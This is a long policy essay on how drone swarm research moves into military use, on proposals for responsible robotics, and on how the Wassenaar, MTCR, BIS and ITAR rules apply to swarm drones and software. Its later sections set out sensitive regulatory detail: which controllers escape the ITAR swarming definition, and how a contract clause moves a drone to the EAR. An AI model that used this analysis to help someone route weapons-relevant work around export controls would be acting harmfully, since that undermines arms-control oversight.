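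Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that Auterion used a swarm of 20 drones in a military exercise. An operator spotted four vehicles, and the drones then attacked them on their own. Meier said the software could handle hundreds of drones, far more than the company had tested by January 2026. Auterion says that in another demonstration, first-person-view drones attacked at low altitude while fixed-wing aircraft did reconnaissance and struck from farther away.

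PX4, MAVLink and Meier himself clearly moved from ETH Zurich to the defence industry, but it is less clear that any swarm research did. Nemyx appeared 13 years after the sFly paper, and Auterion did not credit sFly's methods in its launch announcement. The company probably wrote most of the coordination software itself and used a reliable autopilot from the university to run it. That autopilot was still a substantial contribution, and it came from a project with civil funders, so removing military money from universities would not have stopped it.

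Since then, PX4 and MAVLink have become openly military as well as civilian. The Dronecode Foundation, the non-profit that maintains them, launched a working group on a military version of MAVLink in May 2026. Its *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) describes a two-day event that July at Auterion's factory in Virginia, where teams from 14 companies, some of them direct competitors, completed seven working integrations. The aim is to let an armed force fit one company's payload to another's aircraft without weeks of custom engineering. A representative of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme attended.

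These companies came despite the word "military" in the name. They had a practical reason to, since the new version works with the civilian one, which more than a million vehicles already use. Defence companies also now write much of the code that civilians download. According to the Dronecode Foundation, Auterion made about 38% of the contributions to its projects in 2024 and ETH Zurich made 2%. Contributors with no stated employer made most of the rest.

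ETH Zurich told Swiss television that it regretted the military use of PX4 but had no legal way to stop it, since manufacturers may adapt the code as phone makers adapt Android. Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones* also quotes Auterion as replying that the possibility of military use "applies to all dual-use technologies". That is a fair description of PX4, which anyone can copy, but not of Nemyx, which Auterion designed for attack.

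### From a damaged building to a defence company

People who change jobs can take with them knowledge that isn't in any code repository. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, American and Japanese researchers used ground and aerial robots to map the top three floors of a damaged university building in Sendai. *Collaborative Mapping of an Earthquake-Damaged Building via Ground and Aerial Robots* (Michael, Shen and colleagues, 2012) presents the maps that the robots made individually and as a team. Its 13 authors included Vijay Kumar, the Pennsylvania roboticist who objected when people grouped his robots with weapons. The lead author, Nathan Michael, became chief technology officer of Shield AI, an American defence company whose Hivemind software flies aircraft without a pilot.

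According to his biography on Shield AI's website, Nathan Michael helped to develop a two-robot system "to assist in the disaster response" after the Fukushima nuclear accident. This description is generous, because the experiments took place in an empty university building. It also shows that disaster work can be useful publicity for a defence company long after it has helped researchers to win grants.

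According to an interview published by Shield AI (2019), Michael was both the company's technology chief and the director of a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that worked on robots for places without satellite positioning. Ideas could have passed regularly between the company and the laboratory without a publication or contract to record them.

His career already had military ties before that. The biography lists research programmes supported by DARPA, the Army, Navy and Air Force research bodies and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, as well as by the NSF, NASA and others. The list covers his whole career, so it doesn't show who paid for the earthquake work in Sendai. Kumar's university belonged to an Army-sponsored consortium on small reconnaissance robots, according to JPL's *Micro Autonomous Systems Collaborative Technology Alliance (MAST CTA)*. It is therefore plausible that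 the Army funded the Sendai work, but the university's membership doesn't show that it did.

Shield AI is now a major supplier. Its *Scaling What Works, Building What's Next* (2026) lists Hivemind on 30 classes of vehicle and gives the company's valuation as $12.7 billion. *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the US Air Force chose the company's software for its programme of combat drones that accompany crewed fighters. Michael's career is good evidence that an expert in multi-robot systems moved into a senior position in the defence industry, but it does not show that Hivemind uses the mapping method from Sendai, or how often such moves happen. Following the careers of everyone who wrote a swarm paper in a given year would give a much better estimate of how often they do.

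### What a reader still has to supply

Papers are the hardest route to document because reading one leaves no trace. It is easier to estimate how much work a reader would still have to do. The PIXHAWK paper is a good example because Meier and colleagues explain their practical problems unusually well.

Meier and colleagues' drone worked out its position from camera images, but each image took about 16 to 19 milliseconds to reach the computer. A drone turning at 100 degrees a second turns 1.9 degrees in 19 milliseconds, so software that treats the image as current will misplace a wall ten metres away by about a third of a metre. The team solved this by having the motion sensor trigger the camera and record the exact time of each image. They note that the delay is otherwise unknown. A reader who copied only the equations might get a drone that keeps misjudging its position for no obvious reason.

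Even with the published designs, the reader would not have had a drone ready for the field. The test flights relied on printed markers on the floor, the flight controllers were not well tuned, and the drone warned of obstacles but did not steer around them. Building a swarm would then require going through every stage on the readiness scale between a few robots in a laboratory and hundreds outdoors.

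Established companies find this work slow too. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reports Shield AI's statement that its Hivemind software helped Honeywell Aerospace achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54. The figure comes from the seller, but if it is roughly right, an experienced aerospace company would otherwise have needed about a year. Honeywell could read the same papers as anyone else. Hivemind saved it the labour of making the parts work together, which open code can also reduce but a paper usually can't.

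### The case against complete openness

The roboticist Righetti and the arms-control researcher Boulanin argue that open papers, software and hardware make it easier for both states and armed groups to build a robot weapon or to add a capability, such as swarming, to a weapon they already have. Besides Betaflight and ROS-M, they cite the Islamic State group's use of commercial drones with open-source software called "QGround", presumably QGroundControl, which Meier also created. Righetti and Boulanin expect the problem to grow as AI models for robots become more general, because a model that can operate many kinds of machine takes less engineering to misuse.

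Biology and nuclear science have rules on who may do certain research, where they may do it and whether they may publish it. Righetti and Boulanin want robotics to develop its own guidance and possibly regulation.

The comparison with biology is weak in one respect. Anyone who orders synthetic DNA has to go through a supplier, who can ask what it is for, whereas a drone builder needs no such supplier. Modules that run PX4 cost as little as €100, according to Swissinfo. Withholding one piece of robotics software therefore does less to stop a weapon than withholding a dangerous gene sequence might, unless the builder can't get that software elsewhere, which is sometimes the case for swarms.

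### Four proposals and their weak points

Education is the easiest of Righetti and Boulanin's proposals to carry out. They would teach about misuse within core robotics courses, for example while students design a system for a particular task, because students tend to see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. Teachers would need training first, but no government would have to agree. Education does not stop people who already know their work can be used for weapons, such as Auterion's founder, but it could help students who would rather not contribute to weapons recognise when they might be doing so.

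Righetti and Boulanin also want incentives for risk assessment. Funders could require an assessment before they pay, and journals could review it as part of the paper. Professional bodies could supply checklists, and prizes would reward good work with little bureaucracy. But assessment could become just another form to fill in, because researchers want to publish and the scoring leaves them room to be lenient. In Righetti and Boulanin's example, the grid that multiplies likelihood by severity marks a score of 6 as high risk, but the key beneath it puts 6 in both the medium and the high band. Medium risk calls for precautions and high risk for drastic action. The grid is only an illustration, but a funder would have to settle details like these and have someone outside the team check the score.

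The scale of military use is also hard to foresee. An honest assessor of PIXHAWK in 2012 might well have predicted military use, since the project was making small drones more autonomous and planned to make them swarm. The assessor would probably not have predicted a war in which both sides used drones in enormous numbers, and would also have had to weigh the risk of military use against the equally uncertain benefits of an open research platform.

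Limits on spreading high-risk material are the most controversial proposal. Conferences and preprint servers could screen papers, and code repositories could ask users who they are and what they intend to do, as gene-synthesis companies do. Righetti and Boulanin suggest ranking research by risk, leaving the lowest category unrestricted and keeping the highest out of mainstream venues. They worry that laboratories, companies or governments might use such a system as an excuse to keep research to themselves.

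Restricting open code could cause a large scientific loss. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* counts 9,901 contributors to PX4 from 994 organisations and calls it the leading research platform for drones. Many of them would probably not have taken part if they had needed permission to see the code. Foreign substitutes are also a serious problem for restrictions. If a European laboratory restricted its software for flying a swarm through a forest, users could download the code from Zhejiang University instead. Restrictions make most sense for a mature swarm package that has no open equivalent, and the developers would have to impose them before the first release because they could not recall copies afterwards.

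In the same proposal, Righetti and Boulanin recommend a public record of real cases of misuse, listing the technology, place and purpose in each case. Such a record would not hinder research. Armed forces would keep many cases secret, but even a partial record would provide better evidence than the handful of examples people now cite.

Red lines are uses that roboticists agree to rule out. Developers could write them into licences, then sue violators or deny them updates. But a licence that forbids military use is not open source by the usual definition, which does not allow restrictions on what the software is used for. Denying updates would not put pressure on an army whose programmers can maintain their own copy, because it only works on customers who depend on the supplier.

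The developers of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, voted not to involve the project or its core developers in weaponised systems, as one of them explains in a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*. Ukraine nevertheless used ArduPilot in its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. This did not break the developers' voluntary commitment, which covered their own work but not other people's use of the code.

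The attack also shows how hard it would be to agree on stricter limits. Many roboticists would defend Ukraine's use of the software and condemn the same use by Russia, but it would be hard to write that distinction into a licence. Righetti and Boulanin concede that views of what is acceptable are highly subjective, and that self-imposed rules may not be a strong enough legal basis for holding violators to account.

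### The robot makers' pledge

In a 2022 open letter, six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and its Chinese competitor Unitree, jointly opposed adding weapons to general-purpose robots and asked governments for regulation. Righetti and Boulanin call such efforts "very narrow in scope". They also found in January 2026 that robotics still had no regulation of its own, so the companies' request had achieved little by then.

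The companies' promises about their own products are easier to enforce, because a company that sells a robot and supplies its updates has some power over the buyer. Boston Dynamics, for example, prohibits customers from weaponising its general-purpose robots. It is hard to tell how well all the signatories have kept their promises, because companies seldom announce that they have refused a customer.

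The pledge has a larger gap for swarms. It covers weapons fitted to general-purpose robots, but a military swarm can consist of purpose-built attack drones that run borrowed software. Open Robotics, another signatory, develops ROS. The US Army was already testing combat vehicles with ROS-based software two years before the letter. Those vehicles are military by design, so Open Robotics has no reason under the pledge to object.

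## What the Wassenaar and missile control lists cover

Robot makers can promise not to arm their products, but only a government can require an export licence. Many governments decide which exports need one using two shared lists, from the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The fifth premise is that export rules let much swarm research and technology through, partly because it is labelled civilian. How much gets through depends first on the criteria in the lists.

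### Common lists and national licences

Wassenaar succeeded COCOM, a group of 17 states that restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the arrangement as a voluntary association with no treaty behind it and no formal way to enforce compliance. Members usually meet once a year in Vienna and agree on the lists by consensus. Each government then puts the lists into its own law and decides on its own licences, so one member can approve a sale that another would refuse.

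The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names the 42 members, which include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan, South Korea and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Iran and Israel are not members. China has its own export controls, but it has no vote on the Wassenaar lists and no commitment to follow them. China's drone industry is so large that a buyer whom a German or American company has to refuse may well find a similar aircraft there.

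Any Wassenaar member can keep an item off the common lists. NTI counts "the absence of a veto" among Wassenaar's differences from COCOM, which is true only in the sense that each government can choose how far to follow the consensus. SIPRI's summary *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted controls on such items anyway. In November 2025 the EU for the first time listed items that the international regimes had not agreed on, and gave them their own "500" series, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List*. A group of countries could therefore control swarm software despite a Russian veto, but they would have to agree on it outside Wassenaar.

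The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) works much like the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members voluntarily pledge to follow common guidelines and apply them through national law, as the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2018) explains. It has about 35 members, including Russia and India but not China.

### Missile limits and small drones

The MTCR's strictest rule covers rockets and drones that can deliver at least 500 kilograms to a distance of at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply a "strong presumption of denial" to any such export. A weaker control applies to drones that can fly 300 kilometres with any payload. Another entry covers drones with a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres, if they can fly autonomously or out of the operator's sight.

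Small swarm drones fall far below these limits. The batteries of the Raytheon team's drones at Fort Campbell lasted between 10 and 20 minutes. At 10 metres a second, a 20-minute flight covers 12 kilometres, compared with the limit of 300. The Sureshastra attack drones that India's air force ordered come much closer. The longer-range versions reach the distance limit, but the aircraft weighs 90 kilograms and cannot carry the 500-kilogram payload.

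The limits also apply to each aircraft separately. Five hundred drones that carry one kilogram each can deliver 500 kilograms together, yet none of them comes near the payload limit. The MTCR was originally designed to slow the spread of missiles for nuclear weapons, not to stop swarm attacks. Limits on each aircraft suit that purpose because nobody can divide a nuclear warhead among 500 small drones.

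The sprayer entry comes closest to covering the software, since it mentions autonomous flight. But a swarm of crop-spraying drones would need a licence because of the size of each drone's tank, whether or not the drones could communicate with each other.

American governments have argued for years that the missile rules are too strict for large drones. In July 2020 President Trump announced that, for drones that exceed both limits but fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, the US would consider exports case by case instead of presuming denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, wrote this into its regulations in January 2021, as its *UAV Policy FAQs* describes. The US interpreted the regime's unchanged text more loosely, which it could do because no international body rules on what the guidelines mean.

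New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defended the change by calling the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an American air-power think tank, complained that China was exploiting US restraint for commercial and political gain. The US has since loosened its policy further. BIS eased its rules for civil drones in January 2026, shortly after the State Department took similar action on military ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Eased on Civil Drones*.

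These changes make little difference to the typical member of a swarm, which was never subject to the presumption of denial. But they could affect a large drone that carries a swarm to its target, like the "mothership" in the University of Nebraska's project.

### Wassenaar's drone entry

Wassenaar's dual-use list sets much lower thresholds. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) reproduces the drone entry, number 9A012. A drone falls under it if its makers designed it for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight and it meets either of these conditions:

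- It can stay in the air for at least an hour.
- It can stay in the air for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour (25 knots).

Exporters calculate the flight time for still air at sea level. The entry also lists equipment for turning a crewed aircraft into a drone, and certain engines for flight above 15,240 metres. Neither this entry nor the MTCR's drone entry mentions coordination between machines, so drones that fly equally long in the same wind have the same status whether or not they can join a swarm.

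Endurance is a reasonable measure of what one aircraft can do, but a group can make up for short flights by taking turns. If a site is five minutes' flight from the launch point, a drone with 25 minutes of endurance can fly there, watch for 15 minutes and fly back. If a crew then takes five minutes to change the battery, each drone can watch the site for 15 minutes of every 30. Two drones can therefore keep constant watch while the batteries last, though neither meets the entry's lower limit of 30 minutes. This doesn't work over longer distances, because a drone that needs 12 minutes to reach the site can watch it for only about a minute.

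The entry has not visibly moved closer to covering swarms since then. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) records that Wassenaar published new lists on 5 December 2025. The chair's statement highlights changes for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes, paragliders and ceramic materials, but none for drones. When the EU brought its own list into line in September 2026, the main additions were in chipmaking, advanced computing and 3D printing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Wassenaar's next plenary was due in December 2026.

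### How the lists reach software

Control lists cover software and know-how mostly through the goods they serve. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* sets out the two main tests. Software is controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item, or if a list names it directly. Technical information is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance that puts the item on the list.

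Swarm research mostly fails the second test. Drones are on the dual-use list because of their endurance and tolerance of wind, and an auction algorithm improves neither. An engineer who explains to a foreign colleague how robots should bid for jobs is sharing knowledge an army might want, but nobody needs that knowledge to keep a drone in the air for an hour.

The test for software is broader. A coordination program specially written to operate a listed four-hour drone could count as software for its use, but the same program written for a 20-minute drone, or for robots in general, probably would not. SIPRI adds that some governments interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others.

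Wassenaar's separate munitions list covers military software and technology, so members can control a program designed for an attack swarm because of its military purpose. Governments can also use "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted items if the buyer intends them for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Many armies belong to countries that are not under an embargo, so the military-use control does not apply to them. Published code and basic scientific research are generally exempt from the lists.

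Enforcement is difficult even where the law is clear. A customs officer can open a crate of drones, but officials may have to audit a company's computers to find out whether an engineer emailed a swarm program abroad. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporters.

### What the United States changed in 2026

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make it easier to export American civil drones to foreign partners. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so in two steps. The first was an interim rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), which took effect on 20 January. It applied to drones in the middle band of Wassenaar's entry, which can fly for between 30 minutes and an hour and tolerate enough wind to meet the entry's threshold. Exporters had needed a licence to send these drones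 to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*, the rule removed this requirement for Wassenaar members other than Malta, Russia and Ukraine.

The interim rule also let exporters send some drones with a range over 300 kilometres to close partners without an individual licence, if they notified and reported the exports. Drones able to carry 500 kilograms that far remained excluded. BIS expected these changes to reduce licence applications by only about 30 a year. That low estimate could mean either that American companies exported few such drones or that the licence requirement had deterred them.

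The second step, a final rule that took effect on 13 August, went much further. In it, BIS (2026) raised the threshold for national-security controls to three hours' endurance and dropped wind tolerance as a criterion. It also removed those controls from software and technology for drones below that threshold. Lester (2026) points out in *BIS eases US export controls on drones* that much civilian drone software, including operating software updates, can now go to most destinations without a licence.

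BIS kept missile controls on drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. It also still requires a licence to export a short-endurance drone to most countries if the drone carries certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation sensors. The reason, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, is that an adversary could otherwise buy a cheap drone and remove the expensive sensor. A rescue swarm could therefore need licences for the thermal cameras that help it find survivors, though not for the software that divides up the search.

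Exporters also have to check for military buyers and uses in six countries, which WSGR, another law firm, lists as Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Separate rules still restrict exports to Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other places. The checks target particular adversaries more than the spread of military capability. An exporter could usually sell a civilian drone with under three hours' endurance, and its software, to an army in a country on neither list without a licence.

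### Three drones before and after

Take three American civil drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight. None has a controlled sensor, a sprayer, a military design or a range of 300 kilometres. The model that can fly for 45 minutes can handle 25-knot gusts.

| Endurance | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | Outside the drone entry; no licence for most countries | No change | Inside the entry; no licence for most countries, but military checks |
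| 45 minutes | Licence for all countries except Australia, Canada and the UK | No licence for most Wassenaar members either | No licence for most countries, but military checks |
| 4 hours | Licence for all countries except Australia, Canada and the UK | No change | No change |

An easing of the rules unexpectedly put the 25-minute drone on the list. When BIS rewrote the entry, it removed the minimum flight time, so the entry now covers every drone designed to fly beyond the operator's sight, however briefly. WSGR warns that the military checks may now apply to some drones and software they did not cover before. The 2026 changes may therefore have slightly tightened control of small swarm drones sold to China, while sales to most other buyers already needed no licence.

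The largest change, which the table doesn't show, is for drones with two hours' endurance. Until August they needed a licence for export to almost every country, and now they need one for very few. The four-hour drone keeps its old status only if it flies slower than 75 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would cover 300 kilometres and also come under the missile controls.

The American rule changes only American law. Britain's list of December 2025 still has the one-hour limit and the wind test, so a British company would need a licence to export a 45-minute drone that an American competitor could send to most countries without one. Both governments follow the same Wassenaar entry, but each member decides how much to require of its exporters, as under the missile guidelines.

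### When is a swarm drone military?

BIS also explained how to recognise a drone designed for military use, which comes under a stricter entry whatever its endurance. That entry would probably cover certain drones able to do "military reconnaissance, surveillance, or combat support". BIS said exporters should also check whether the maker has added any feature, however minor, for a military customer that a civil or commercial version would not have. It said other capabilities might count too, but did not name them.

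Swarming could be such a feature. A company seeking the lighter treatment would argue that farms, delivery firms and rescuers need coordinated drones too, so swarming belongs in a civil product. This is one place in the rules where a civilian purpose could lower the level of control. But the company's case would depend more on swarming having both civilian and military uses than on the drone's label. Calling the drone "civilian" in a brochure would not help much if no civil customer wanted swarming, and swarms have had few civil customers so far.

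The label matters even less under the endurance and range limits. An official applying them needs to know how long and how far the drone can fly, which does not depend on whether it is used for a flood survey or a raid. The lists therefore support the first half of the premise, that export rules let much through, considerably better than they support the second.

### Would tighter lists help?

Critics have a good case that the present lists, by controlling single aircraft, miss the software and numbers that make a swarm dangerous. IPRI (2025), a think tank in Islamabad, observes that arms control sorts weapons into categories such as drones, missiles and munitions, and that it is unclear where swarms belong. ORF's *A Plague On The Horizon* (2024), from an Indian think tank, argues that motivated states could use national export controls to limit transfers of swarms. Such controls would not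 need Russia's consent. The United States already has an entry for swarming drones in ITAR, its rules for military exports.

Deciding what a new dual-use entry should say is harder. An entry based on the number of drones would also cover EHang's light show if the threshold were low enough to cover the small groups that coordinate in Ukraine. A better test would be whether the drones can divide up the remaining work after losing a member. That test would exclude the light show, but it would include most rescue swarms and even three robots that assign tasks through a simple auction, which a student could program in an afternoon.

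The exemption for published code would exclude most university software from a new entry on swarm software, and governments can already control software that a defence company designed for attack. That leaves mature civilian swarm software that its owner has not published, and there seems to be very little of it so far. Today a swarm entry would mostly add paperwork, though it might become useful if delivery or farming companies started to sell reliable software for controlling hundreds of drones.

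Opponents of tighter controls argue that they only move sales elsewhere. *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) reports that BIS concluded the old thresholds had stopped working because drones that met them were on sale around the world. *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (Cassidy Levy Kent, 2026) adds that licence requirements might have encouraged foreign partners to buy from America's competitors. This is plausible because China is outside both regimes, and a buyer refused an American quadcopter that can fly for 45 minutes has plenty of alternatives.

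These sources have an interest in the answer, since BIS was carrying out an order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance" and the law firms advise exporters. The president announced tariffs of 25% or 100% on many imported drones and parts on the day the August rule took effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). The government was clearly trying to build up an industry as well as correct an outdated list.

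Their argument is also stronger for aircraft than for software. Cheap quadcopters are sold worldwide, but that does not show that anyone can buy software that reliably coordinates a hundred of them under jamming. RISE took Northrop Grumman about four years. Yet BIS released the software along with the aircraft, using the same three-hour threshold for both. It could have kept a narrower control on coordination software that works at scale and has no open equivalent, much as it did for thermal cameras.

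An American licence requirement would probably slow a small or poor buyer more than a large one. China has its own swarm programmes and published research, so the requirement would have little effect there. An armed group or a government with few engineers might have to wait longer, or pay more, for something that works. Writing about AI models, SIPRI warns that controls on everything widely useful would seriously disrupt ordinary trade. A broad control on robot coordination would do the same.

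### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether it should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

Any such rules would concern weapons, whereas export lists concern trade in goods, software and know-how. The rules need not affect a university that publishes a coverage algorithm or a company that sells a civilian drone. They may not cover every military swarm either, since drones can divide up a search among themselves while a person approves each attack. But they could cover a single drone that chooses its own target.

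A UN text could still influence licensing. SIPRI points out that export officials have no agreed norm for deciding which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify strict treatment. If governments agree to prohibit certain kinds of autonomous weapon, officials would have firmer grounds for refusing to license software to a buyer building one.

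## Research exemptions and the legal force of the civilian label

Under the shared control lists, most cases depend on how far and how long a drone can fly, so the stated purpose of the research rarely matters. Wording matters more under American law. The State Department licenses military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include the US Munitions List. BIS licenses dual-use and commercial items under the milder Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under both sets of rules, a university can usually keep its research results free of control by keeping them open. A sentence in a Pentagon contract can also move some drones from ITAR to the EAR.

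### What makes research fundamental

The fundamental research exemption covers the results of basic and applied work in science or engineering that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. According to the University of South Florida's *Export Control Exclusions*, a project loses the exemption if the university or the researcher accepts limits on publication, or limits on access such as a citizenship requirement.

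The definition does not require a civilian purpose. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) confirmed that research free of such restrictions is in the public domain even if the US government paid for it. The University of Nebraska's swarm project, which the Army funded for surveillance and target acquisition, could therefore qualify on the same terms as an NSF-funded flood-mapping project.

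Research loses the exemption if the sponsor can veto publication. The exemption exists because there is little point in keeping a result from one foreign colleague if everybody will soon be able to read it, but a result that the sponsor can suppress may never become public. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns that research can also lose the exemption if a professor signs a separate confidentiality agreement with the sponsor, even if the university's own contract contains no restriction. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, from Oregon State University, which took part in OFFSET, gives a similar warning about accommodating a sponsor's wishes on foreign nationals.

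The exemption covers information but not equipment. A professor who can describe a swarm controller at a conference in Zurich without a licence may still need one to take the controller there. According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, ITAR's version is also limited to accredited universities and colleges in the United States. A company such as Raytheon BBN therefore could not use it for its own share of OFFSET.

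The status of unpublished results is less certain. According to the same guidance, they may not count as public under ITAR until a government agency approves their release. AUECO, an association of university export-control officers, described as common a more generous reading in which the exemption takes research results out of ITAR altogether. Laboratories that have published a paper but not its code could therefore get different advice at different universities.

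### When teaching a student is an export

If a professor in Texas gives controlled technical data to a doctoral student from India, American law treats this as an export to India, even if the data never leaves the building. This is known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to students who are permanent residents of the United States.

UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases* notes that no licence is needed to share scientific, mathematical or engineering principles that universities commonly teach. Reynolds's flocking rules and the coverage formula should easily qualify for this exemption, since both are now standard material.

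The rules become stricter when the student works on a particular machine. Oklahoma State University's *Export Controls on UAVs/UASs* sets out how they differ:

- For most dual-use drones under the EAR, flying the drone is not enough to make a deemed export. The student would have to learn controlled know-how, for instance by carrying out several tasks such as installing, maintaining and repairing it, or by working with its design documents. Whether this requires a licence depends on the student's nationality.
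- For less sensitive military items that the EAR covers, known as the "600 series", operating the drone can be enough.
- For a drone under ITAR, a foreign student of any nationality needs government permission even to have access to it.

Two students in the same laboratory may therefore have different rights to the same source code, and the drone's classification matters a great deal.

### The swarming entry, clause by clause

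Category VIII of the Munitions List covers aircraft. Its paragraph (h)(12) controls drone "flight control systems and vehicle management systems with swarming capability". In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, had the same wording as the Code of Federal Regulations' *The United States Munitions List* (2020).

Later amendments appear not to have changed it. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) mainly changed how Category VIII treats parts and test equipment for advanced aircraft. In August 2026, the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) eased the rules for civil aircraft fitted with missile defences, but excluded unmanned aircraft. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports two more rules that September, on underwater vehicles and on policies for denying licences.

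A parenthesis in the entry defines swarming capability. It begins with "i.e.", so its conditions are a definition and not a set of examples.

The entry applies to the controller, the system that flies the drones. The Department of State explained in 2013 that paragraph (h) covers parts whether their aircraft is on the military or the dual-use list, so a controller is still covered when it is put in a hobby quadcopter. The entry sets no minimum range, weight or number of drones, and it does not cover ground robots.

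The entry covers only drones that respond to each other "without human input". A light show on preset paths does not meet this condition. A swarm that gets its goal from an operator probably does, since otherwise the entry would exclude most military swarms too.

The separation rule for a flock satisfies the requirement to avoid collisions. It is less clear whether a flock flies "in formations", because it stays together without keeping a fixed shape.

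The drones must be able to adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". The entry does not specify whether the slash means "or" or "and". If it means "or", adjusting to a tree or a gust of wind is enough. Few civilian flocks would qualify if it means "and", because they don't face threats.

**Coordinated targeting.** The definition ends with "or, if weaponized, coordinate targeting". It is unclear how much of the preceding list this replaces. Let I stand for interaction without human input, C for avoiding collisions, F for formations, A for adaptation and T for coordinated targeting by armed drones. The test could be either

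I and C and F and (A or T)

or

I and ((C and F and A) or T)

Armed drones that share out targets but never fly in formation would pass only the lower test. For unarmed drones, T is false, so both tests become I and C and F and A, which is the test that matters to most universities.

### Four university demonstrations

The table applies the unarmed test to four hypothetical demonstrations, assuming that an ordinary obstacle counts as a change in the operational environment.

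| Demonstration | Interaction | Collisions avoided by the drones | Formation | Real-time adaptation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light show on preset paths | No | No | Yes | No | Outside the entry |
| Loose flock in an empty hall | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Formation flown through a wood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside the entry |
| Drones that divide a search by auction and fly separately | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes | Probably outside |

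The last row is surprising because the entry focuses on formation flying rather than the division of work that distinguishes a capable swarm. A controller that could only divide up searches might fall outside the entry, even though an army would find it more useful than one that could only hold a formation. But a large system such as RISE may well be able to do both, and the entry covers a capability whether or not anyone uses it.

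An older version of the test was easier for an unarmed flock to meet. It required drones to avoid collisions and "stay together", a phrase that Oklahoma State University's guidance still uses. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) records a commenter's request to exclude the sense-and-avoid systems of commercial drones. The department replied that avoiding collisions was only part of the test, and that nobody had given an example of a commercial controller that also kept drones together. By 2020 the test required formations and real-time adaptation, which probably narrowed it.

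The published paper by the team in the wood is not export-controlled, but their controller is a military item, even when fitted to a civilian drone. Their unpublished code and designs may also be controlled technical data, since the Department of State confirmed in 2016 that Category VIII's paragraph on technical data already covers software. A foreign student could therefore read the team's paper, and perhaps help to write it, but still need a licence to work on the controller. UCCS's *Use of Drones and Export Control Compliance* warns researchers at Colorado Springs that non-public source code and flight-control software may be controlled.

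### One sentence in a Pentagon contract

The label has its clearest legal effect in paragraph (f) of Category VIII, which puts developmental aircraft on the Munitions List if the Defense Department funds them. Note 1 exempts an aircraft from the paragraph if the contract identifies it "as being developed for both civil and military applications". It also exempts aircraft already in production and those the government has formally assigned to the EAR. The paragraph applies to development contracts dated 16 April 2014 or later.

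Suppose two universities use Pentagon money to develop identical small drones, which have no military equipment and are not otherwise on the Munitions List. One contract describes the drone as a reconnaissance aircraft, and the other adds that it is also for surveying crops. Because of this difference in stated purpose alone, the first drone falls under ITAR and the second under the EAR, where short-endurance civil drones have needed few licences since August 2026.

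Universities had asked for a provision like this. A commenter on the draft rules feared a "chilling effect" if the products of Pentagon-funded fundamental research went onto the Munitions List, and the Department of State added the note in 2013. The department also distinguished developing an aircraft under a Pentagon contract from doing fundamental research, which was already exempt. The note therefore matters most for the hardware research projects build.

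Researchers need the Pentagon's agreement to obtain this release, because the sentence has to be in the contract or another funding document. A press release about disaster relief has no effect. Civilian funding is not a substitute either. The Department of State said in January 2025 that certain parts designed only for Pentagon-funded developmental aircraft stay under paragraph (f) even if another agency shares the cost.

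The list uses the formula for more than drones. The 2020 edition has almost the same note for developmental ships, large guns, ammunition and protective equipment. The 2025 revisions added developmental exoskeletons, with the standard exclusions. This suggests that officials adopted the formula as a general way of sorting Pentagon research, without considering its effect on swarms.

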